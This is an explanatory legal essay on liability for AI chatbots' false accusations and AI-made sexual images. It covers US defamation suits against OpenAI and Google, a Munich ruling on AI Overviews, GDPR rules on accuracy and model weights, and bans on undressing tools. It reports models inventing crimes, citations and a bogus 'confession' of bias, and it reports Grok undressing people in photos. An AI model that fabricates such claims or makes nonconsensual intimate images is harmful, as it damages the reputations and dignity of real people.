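Disclaimers are accurate, and they give users who read them good reason to check an accusation before believing it. But companies market the same products as research tools, and a general warning doesn't help a reader tell which of ten statements is false. False citations make this worse because they suggest that someone has already checked the claim. Keene says that Google's false claim about his life sentence came with the words "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article didn't contain it.

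The Georgia court also relied on the fact that Riehl hadn't believed the answer. Under Delaware law, the recipient doesn't have to believe a statement as long as they would understand it as defamatory, so disbelief, which hurt Walters most, might matter less in Starbuck's case.

For images, the same question is whether viewers think they are seeing a real photograph. The woman suing xAI argues that Grok's altered pictures gave the false impression that someone had photographed her in a revealing way. Users who watched Grok make the pictures knew they were fake, but people who came across them later may not have.

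### Whether an answer to one user is publication

Quinn Emanuel's overview explains that a false answer shown to a single user may be enough for defamation, provided that the law treats the AI company as the speaker. The company could argue that the user is responsible, because the user wrote the prompt and the company didn't know what the model would produce. Users who pass on a false answer can also be liable, and the saved conversation may show whether they had reason to doubt it.

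Publication is often harder to prove than to define. If plaintiffs ask a chatbot about themselves, only they see the answer. A test like the one for Odile Tarnbrook could therefore show that a model produces a false accusation without proving that anyone else has seen it. Brian Hood faced a similar difficulty before he dropped his planned lawsuit.

Starbuck says that the false statements reached his children, his colleagues, and two people who approached him in 2025 to ask about the statements or to say they believed them. He also says that Google's AI generated a response stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

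Google objected that Starbuck couldn't call its AI unreliable and then rely on the AI's answer. Adams replied that at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favor. She thought it at least possible that the AI kept track of its users and had counted them correctly.

The number is very weak technical evidence, because a language model can't learn from its training text how many people will later receive its answers. Unless Google had connected the model to its usage records, the number was almost certainly made up. Google's own records, which Starbuck's lawyers can request in discovery, would be much better evidence. Adams acknowledged that he may find it hard to prove who received the statements. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two people would probably have to be named and questioned.

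Keene has tried to avoid this problem. His amended complaint lists people by name who, he says, saw the same or similar results.

### Fault and the effect of a warning

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. Walters needed to show what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would take and that OpenAI had not taken them, but he offered evidence of neither. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce fabrication were "industry-leading", and Walters didn't call an expert to dispute this.

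Goldman notes that this test favors the largest companies, because they mostly set the industry's standard and smaller developers may struggle to meet it. A better-prepared plaintiff could compare products, as Senator Blackburn did with Gemma and Gemini, if the products were similar enough for a fair comparison.

Actual malice is harder to prove. The court classed Walters as a public figure because his radio program reaches 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment, as OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer to Riehl would probably be false. When the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was. It is hard to say that a model "knew" anything in the legal sense,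 and its developers don't see each answer before the user does.

Plaintiffs therefore try to prove knowledge by warning the company. Quinn Emanuel objects that courts usually judge fault at the time of publication, so a complaint that arrives afterward comes too late. This makes sense for a newspaper article, which an editor approves once. But a chatbot composes a new answer for each user, so a complaint about one answer arrives before later answers are published.

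Starbuck's case follows that order. In December 2023 and February 2024, he complained publicly to Google that its chatbot Bard, Gemini's predecessor, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over date from August 14 to October 17. They include false claims that he had raped a minor, shot a man in the leg and taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

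Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says the ruling is about Bard, but Starbuck uses the Bard statements only as evidence that Google knew of the problem.

This argument has a gap because Adams hadn't seen the letters. Learning of one false claim doesn't tell a company about a different one that its model fabricates a week later. She accepted that the letters might have identified the same 22 claims and reached the people who could act on them, and discovery will show whether they did.

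Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no precedent requiring Starbuck to do so in his complaint. The question could still matter at trial, because blocking a name is much easier than stopping a model from fabricating information.

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is another alleged admission in the output of Google's AI, which described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced this output. Adams called Starbuck's theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before discovery. Calvert (2026) discusses the theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a commentary on using a chatbot's output to prove its maker's malice.

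A model can make up a confession as easily as an accusation, especially if the question suggests one. A name-swap test would be better evidence of political bias, as it would for Blackburn's similar claim, but even a clear difference between names wouldn't show that Google intended the bias.

Keene's case also depends on repetition. The television series *Black Bird* is about Keene's attempt, while in prison, to get a confession from a suspected serial killer. According to his complaint, Google falsely stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. If so, this looks like the same kind of role error that affected Martin Bernklau.

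Keene says that he complained on May 27 and May 31, 2025, and again after June 27, and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error". His amended complaint of October 14, 2026, alleges that the errors continued:

- On June 15, 2026, an Overview again falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence.
- On July 8, another falsely called him a drug and gun dealer.
- On September 27, a third falsely described him as a former drug "kingpin".
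- On September 28, a fourth stated that his 1996 sentence was partly for a weapons offense, which he says is false.

These are allegations, and Google had not responded to them by mid-October. Some support his argument better than others. If he told Google in 2025 that he was not serving a life sentence, the June statement repeats an error Google knew about. The claims about guns are new, so Google could argue that nobody had warned it about them. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone prominent only in connection with a particular subject, so Keene too must prove actual malice.

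No court in these American cases has ruled that a complaint by itself obliges an AI company to correct its model. A complaint is evidence of what the company knew when the model next made the claim. Courts have also accepted a refusal to retract a false statement as a sign of actual malice. Warnings can help a plaintiff even without a ruling. Before suing Meta, Starbuck repeatedly told the company that its AI was falsely accusing him of taking part in the January 6 riot. They settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias.

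### Harm

Walters admitted under questioning that the false answer had done him no actual harm. He couldn't receive punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Courts sometimes presume damages without proof, but when the statement involves a matter of public concern, the plaintiff must show actual malice, which Walters hadn't done.

Starbuck lives in Tennessee, where courts don't presume damages, and Google argued that Tennessee law should apply. Adams ruled that Starbuck had alleged enough harm even under that law, because evidence of emotional distress can be sufficient. Starbuck said he feared that someone who believed the accusations might attack him or his family.

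Wolf River Electric has the clearest evidence of financial loss. It says customers canceled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars after Google's false statement about a lawsuit, and it claims between $110 million and $210 million in total. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company may need to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses. An individual who loses one job offer would have a much smaller claim.

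### Whether Section 230 protects AI companies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects US website operators from liability for content "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a defamatory comment on a forum, the injured person can sue the user but generally not the forum. Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to a model's output.

An AI company could argue that Section 230 protects it because the information in an answer comes from the writers of the training text, the owners of the retrieved pages and the user who wrote the prompt. The opposing argument is that the company's own system generated the words. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Eugene Volokh and Bambauer conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Volokh is the law professor whose question to ChatGPT produced the false accusation against Jonathan Turley.

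There is little case law so far. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court let claims continue on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. That ruling also came at the dismissal stage and doesn't bind other courts. In its motion against Starbuck, Google relied on publication, actual malice and damages, not on Section 230.

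Whether a chatbot's false statement is protected may depend partly on where the statement came from. The case for protection is strongest when the chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory web page, because another party plainly provided the content. It is weakest for a pure fabrication, such as the one about Turley, because no other party made the claim. A rumor that a model learned in training and retells in its own words falls somewhere between the two. An answer that says a reporter committed the crimes he wrote about is closer to a fabrication, because the original article was true.

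### German rulings, from autocomplete to AI Overviews

German courts faced a version of this problem before chatbots existed. A businessman complained that when people typed his name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud", although he said he had no connection with either. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on his case in May 2013. According to a summary of the ruling by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, Google was responsible in principle for the suggestions because its own program processed users' searches and formed links between terms, rather than passively carrying other people's content. To limit this liability, the Federal Court required Google to act only after it learned of a possible violation.

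Those suggestions resembled an association in a language model, since they reflected which words people had used together, not whether a claim was true. In 2018 the same court gave ordinary search results more protection. It held that a search engine does not have to act until it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that people need search engines to use the web and that the operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages.

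The Munich court had to decide whether either rule covers an AI Overview. In January 2026, someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview began with "Yes" and falsely stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It had attributed information about other companies to the publisher. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

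The publisher and a related company complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar Overview still appeared on February 10. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

Google invoked the protection for search engines, which covers a passive conduit until someone notifies it of an obvious violation (UTS, 2026). On May 28, LG München I rejected that defense and ruled that the Overview was Google's own statement. The text had its own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could also check an Overview against its sources without contacting anyone. The court added that Google's position would leave victims without a remedy, because they couldn't sue the linked websites over claims those sites had never made.

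The judges also rejected Google's argument about disclaimers, which was that users know they have to check AI-generated information against the links. They said that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could look up the truth, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline that many people read without opening the paper. They added that Overviews would be of little use if everyone had to check every link.

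The court considered whether Google should have to check an Overview only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. It refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. In the American cases, a complaint helps to prove what a company knew, while in Germany it can trigger a duty to investigate.

The German claim was easier to prove in other ways. A plaintiff who asks a court to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove fault, so there is no requirement like actual malice. Google had to provide evidence that the seriously damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because the opinions came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction.

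The publishers received a court order but no money. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. It had already changed the Overviews, but the court saw a risk that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. The publishers lost on the Overviews' claim that they worked with a debt collection company, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and they hadn't shown that it was false.

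The reasoning seems to fit Bernklau's situation. His criminal complaint failed because no human had written the false accusations, but an order of this kind requires only that the company is responsible for the output. If Copilot drew on his court reports, which were true, he would have had nobody else to sue. Individuals may also have claims under data protection law, which didn't apply here because both plaintiffs were companies.

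The ruling is an interim injunction from a regional court. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the ruling's theory of liability as unusual. Google was challenging the ruling by mid-June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

In India, the news agency ANI has sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, alleging that ChatGPT attributed fabricated content to it, including an interview with a political figure that never took place. A false attribution can harm both the person described and the publisher named as the source, as when ChatGPT cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article about Turley. ANI's case was still pending in February 2026, and OpenAI disputes the court's jurisdiction.

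## Data protection law and laws on sexual images

A defamation suit can cost more than most people can afford, as Brian Hood found. In the European Union, a person can instead complain to a data protection regulator at no charge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, whether true or false. Separate laws, several of which took effect in 2026, cover sexual images.

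### Accuracy, rectification and erasure

The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to process personal data. Three of its rules matter most to someone a model has falsely accused:

- **Accuracy** (Article 5). The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve.
- **Rectification** (Article 16). A person can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
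- **Erasure** (Article 17). A person can have data deleted in certain cases, such as when the controller processed them unlawfully. There is an exception for freedom of expression and information.

The controller normally has a month to answer a request. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For role errors, such as the one about Martin Bernklau, the right to have incomplete data completed fits better than erasure, which would also remove his true link to the trials.

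The accuracy rule applies even if nobody complains, but the words "reasonable" and "purpose" are open to argument. A developer could argue that its model's purpose is to produce plausible text, not facts. In May 2024, however, a taskforce of European regulators said that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as fact, and that warning them about errors is not enough to satisfy the rule. In the United States, such warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit.

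The GDPR may not cover some false outputs. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether it applies depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. On that view, if the invented reporter Odile Tarnbrook were real, a false answer to "Who is Odile Tarnbrook?" would count as personal data about her, but an obviously fictional story that names her might not.

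### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

Regulators agree that the GDPR can apply to a chatbot's answers. They disagree about whether it also applies to the model that produces them.

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, a German state regulator, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. The models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. A typical program splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". According to the regulator, none of these fragments identifies anyone, and the model's weights reflect only how the fragments tend to follow one another. The regulator contrasts the fragments with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they can point to a particular person.

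Models sometimes reproduce training text about real people, but the authority doubts that this changes the legal position. A plausible answer can match the training data by coincidence, and ruling that out usually takes a technical attack and access to the training data. The Court counts only means of identification that are legal and don't require disproportionate effort.

The authority draws three conclusions:

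1. People can demand access, correction and erasure for what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not for the model itself.
2. The accuracy rule doesn't apply to the model.
3. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, another company can still lawfully use it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in December 2024. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended this. The Board considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it by asking the model questions, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to decide this case by case, considering all the means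 that people are reasonably likely to use.

Two points in the opinion are relevant to false accusations. The Board counts inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically as personal data, so an association between a reporter and the crimes he covered could qualify. The Board also says that a model can't be considered anonymous if it is designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training, but the Board doesn't decide whether a general chatbot fits that description.

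The technical evidence favors the Board for well-known people. Without an attack, Wang and Song got three commercial models to identify more than 90% of the public figures they named. Yona and colleagues could make a model recall facts about a person by switching on a single neuron instead of giving the person's name. The argument about tokens also has exceptions, since GPT-4o's token list includes one performer's full name as a single token.

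Hamburg's argument is stronger for private people, because most of GPT-4o's correct answers about everyday Europeans looked like guesses, the kind of coincidence the authority describes. But the Board's test covers every person in the training data, so a model that reveals stored data about celebrities isn't anonymous, even if it has learned nothing about most other people.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER took a position between the two in 2024, arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application. The same model could then contain personal data when it runs a public chatbot but not when it sorts invoices. The Board's opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts, and it didn't end the discussion. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, sought comments on the subject until August 2025 in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant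 handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

The dispute affects what a person can demand. If Hamburg is right, a provider could meet its duties with an output filter. On the Board's view, the provider and other companies that run the same model may also have to deal with the association in the weights. In serious cases, the Board says, a regulator could order a developer to erase the model itself. It is unclear whether unlearning would satisfy a request for erasure, since removed facts often come back. If the model made up the accusation, only the output matters on either view.

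### The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, a private individual from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT falsely described him as a man who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison.

His question was open and neutral, so the accusation came from ChatGPT. Euronews (2025) notes that the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. These details are weaker evidence than they appear that the model had stored something about him, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a model inventing a family for a Norwegian man could arrive at three sons by chance. The case does not seem to have included a test with other Norwegian names.

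The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on March 20, 2025, arguing that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule (noyb, 2025). It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. A noyb lawyer, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that a small disclaimer "clearly isn't enough".

By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave the false answer about Holmen. OpenAI could argue that little remains to correct if the GDPR applies only to outputs. If it also applies to the weights, the regulator would have to find out whether they still link his name with murder.

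An earlier dispute concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and that blocking it would also block other information about the person.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the Holmen case because OpenAI's European base is in Dublin. The last entry on noyb's case page is an update from the Irish regulator on June 30, 2025. The page still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint. By contrast, the two publishers who sued Google in Munich got an injunction within four months of their first complaint.

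### The Russmedia ruling

On August 1, 2018, someone placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025) says the advertisement used her photographs and phone number without her permission. She sued Russmedia, the company that ran the site.

The EU's Court of Justice decided on December 2, 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) attributes this to the marketplace's processing of the data for its own commercial purposes. The GDPR protects "sensitive" data most strictly, including information about a person's sex life, and the Court applied these stricter rules even though the claim was false.

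The ruling requires a marketplace to act before it publishes an advertisement:

1. It must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data.
2. It must check whether the advertiser is the person described.
3. If not, it must check whether that person has explicitly consented.
4. Without consent, it must refuse the advertisement, unless another GDPR exception applies.

PwC's *ECJ* explains that the operator can't avoid these duties by invoking the EU rule that shields hosts from liability for what their users post. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, sees this as a break with long-standing case law.

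The scope of the ruling is unsettled. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* applies it to other platforms that host users' content. Woods (2025), a law professor, notes that others question how far it can be generalized. Social networks also make money from what users post, so the Court's reasoning could apply to them. But the case was about classified advertisements, which a site can hold back while it checks them. Checking every post on a large network for someone else's sensitive data would be much harder.

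The Russmedia ruling doesn't mention AI models. Its main effect is to remove hosts' protection from liability, which matters less to a company whose own model writes the text, as in the Munich case against Google. The ruling is more relevant when a user posts an AI-made sexual image of someone else. It suggests that a platform may have to check for consent before the image appears, but a court would first have to extend the ruling beyond marketplaces.

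### Sexual images: users and platforms

Three parties can be responsible when AI is used to make a sexual image of a real person: the user who requests or shares the image, the platform that hosts it, and the developer of the tool. The table gives the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | User | Platform | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Publishing an image without consent is a crime; creating one of an adult privately is not | Must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | No specific duty to prevent such images of adults |
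| England and Wales | Sharing, creating or requesting an image without consent is a crime | Must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content; new rules on removal within 48 hours | A 2026 Act creates an offense of making or supplying tools for creating such images |
| European Union | National law decides | Must act on reports of illegal content, with no fixed deadline | Must not offer systems built for this purpose or lacking reasonable safeguards |

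The US rules come from the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its criminal part took effect in May 2025, and platforms have had to follow the 48-hour rule since May 19, 2026. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, can take action against platforms that don't comply.

The Act covers a computer-made image only if it shows uncovered private parts or sexual conduct and a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real one. Many of the pictures Grok made showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the federal removal deadline would probably not apply to them.

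The law in England and Wales goes further. Sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been an offense since January 2024, and creating or requesting one since February 2026. The definition of an intimate image includes images of people whose private parts are covered only by underwear, but it is less clear whether it includes images of people in bikinis.

In the EU, criminal law on these images still differs between countries. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. Denmark is exempt because it has an opt-out from EU rules on criminal law.

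These criminal laws depend on what the user meant to do. The US offense requires a person to publish the image knowingly, and the English one requires them to create it intentionally. Someone who asks for an ordinary picture of a singer and receives a nude one has probably committed neither offense by asking. An association stored in the model can cause this, so any legal responsibility has to fall on the developer or the platform.

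Removal deadlines have a different weakness, which is that somebody has to find the image first. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" such material. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

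The word "associated" covers several situations here. The researchers found manipulated sexual images online for only eight members, all women. For 22, they found pages that put a member's biography or portrait beside links to an undressing tool. For 37, search engines still listed a page under the member's name, although the content had gone or might never have existed. A takedown request can't remove an image that doesn't exist, but such a page still puts the person's name beside sexual terms. If a developer collected the page for training, it would add to the examples of the name and those terms appearing together, which a model can learn from.

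Shultz and colleagues also point out that the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often based abroad. They recommend requiring search engines to remove all results for any domain that the authorities have seized.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has regulated AI tools as well as the images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to make this change. It became law in July and gave companies until December to comply.

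The new AI Act ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent to the generation. The ban covers video and audio as well as pictures. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

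A general image generator could produce such material without its developer wanting it to. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which summarizes the political agreement of May 2026, lists three situations that the ban covers:

- A company offers a system for the purpose of making such content.
- A company offers a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it.
- A deployer uses a system for that purpose.

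The second situation matters most for associations, because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A developer has to put safeguards in place before the product reaches the market. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or explicit activity, so a picture of a woman in a bikini may fall outside it. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so most individual users fall under national criminal law instead. The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which adds parts such as a user interface, so it is unclear how the ban applies to someone who shares only an add-on trained on a celebrity's photographs. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of models with public weights.

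The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

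It is too early to judge the results. On December 3, one day after the deadline, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU. Regulators had had little time to enforce the ban, but the sites had known about the deadline for months.

### Official action and lawsuits over Grok

The Grok scandal, in which users had the chatbot undress people in photographs, began before the EU's ban existed, so regulators have had to use older laws.

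In January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The same month, the UK regulator Ofcom also opened an investigation of X, and California's attorney general told xAI to stop producing such images. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry under the GDPR, which treats a recognizable picture of someone as personal data.

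The Commission had not decided its case by December 3, 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk that X had under control.

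Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which X might argue is a separate service. She concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees with her, a platform couldn't leave a chatbot out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate product. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

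The EU fined X €120 million under the DSA in late 2025 for other violations, before the wave of images began. Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed remedies for those violations. That settlement doesn't resolve the investigation of Grok.

French prosecutors suspect that Elon Musk encouraged the controversy to increase X's value, according to press coverage that Vergnolle cites. This is not a court finding.

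Private lawsuits make broader claims than the official cases do. An amended complaint against xAI alleges that the company left out industry-standard safeguards. Another suit, reported in September 2026, alleges that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Neither claim has been proved. Of these cases, only the second suit directly concerns training data. If it reaches discovery, lawyers may be able to examine training data that outside researchers can't see.

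Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing to go public. It also reports that xAI announced technical restrictions in January. Blocking new images evidently didn't remove all the old ones, since *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June, according to the same article.

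### Duties before anyone complains

Most of these laws apply once somebody has published an image or complained about an answer. There is much less law on what a developer must do before releasing a model.

Among these laws, the GDPR comes closest to requiring tests of the text a model generates about people. It requires controllers to keep personal data accurate, build in data protection from the start, and assess high-risk processing in advance. The EDPB also expects a developer that claims its model is anonymous to document how it tested the model against attempts to extract training data. But a model could pass those tests and still falsely state that a man in Trondheim was convicted of murder, because the tests detect only real training data and not invented claims.

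For images, the new EU ban requires safeguards in advance but doesn't clearly require developers to check whether a model associates particular people with sexual content. A company could install a good output filter without checking whether its model draws some women nude more often than others. The filter wouldn't protect those women if the model's weights became public. In the UK, a developer that ran this check without authorization could break the law.

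US federal law imposes no comparable duty for images of adults. An American developer's main reason to test for false accusations is the risk of a lawsuit. But Walters lost his suit against OpenAI partly because he couldn't show what precautions the company should have taken. If there were a recognized standard for testing names, future plaintiffs could compare a developer's conduct with it.

Proposals for closing the gap differ. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to copy the British idea of liability for failing to prevent an offense, and to judge success by prevention rather than by the number of images removed. Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the best answer while regulators haven't fully enforced the existing ones. The Commission is taking comments until January 8, 2027, on its draft guidelines for the new ban. The final guidelines could state whether "reasonable" safeguards include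 testing a generator with ordinary prompts that name real people.
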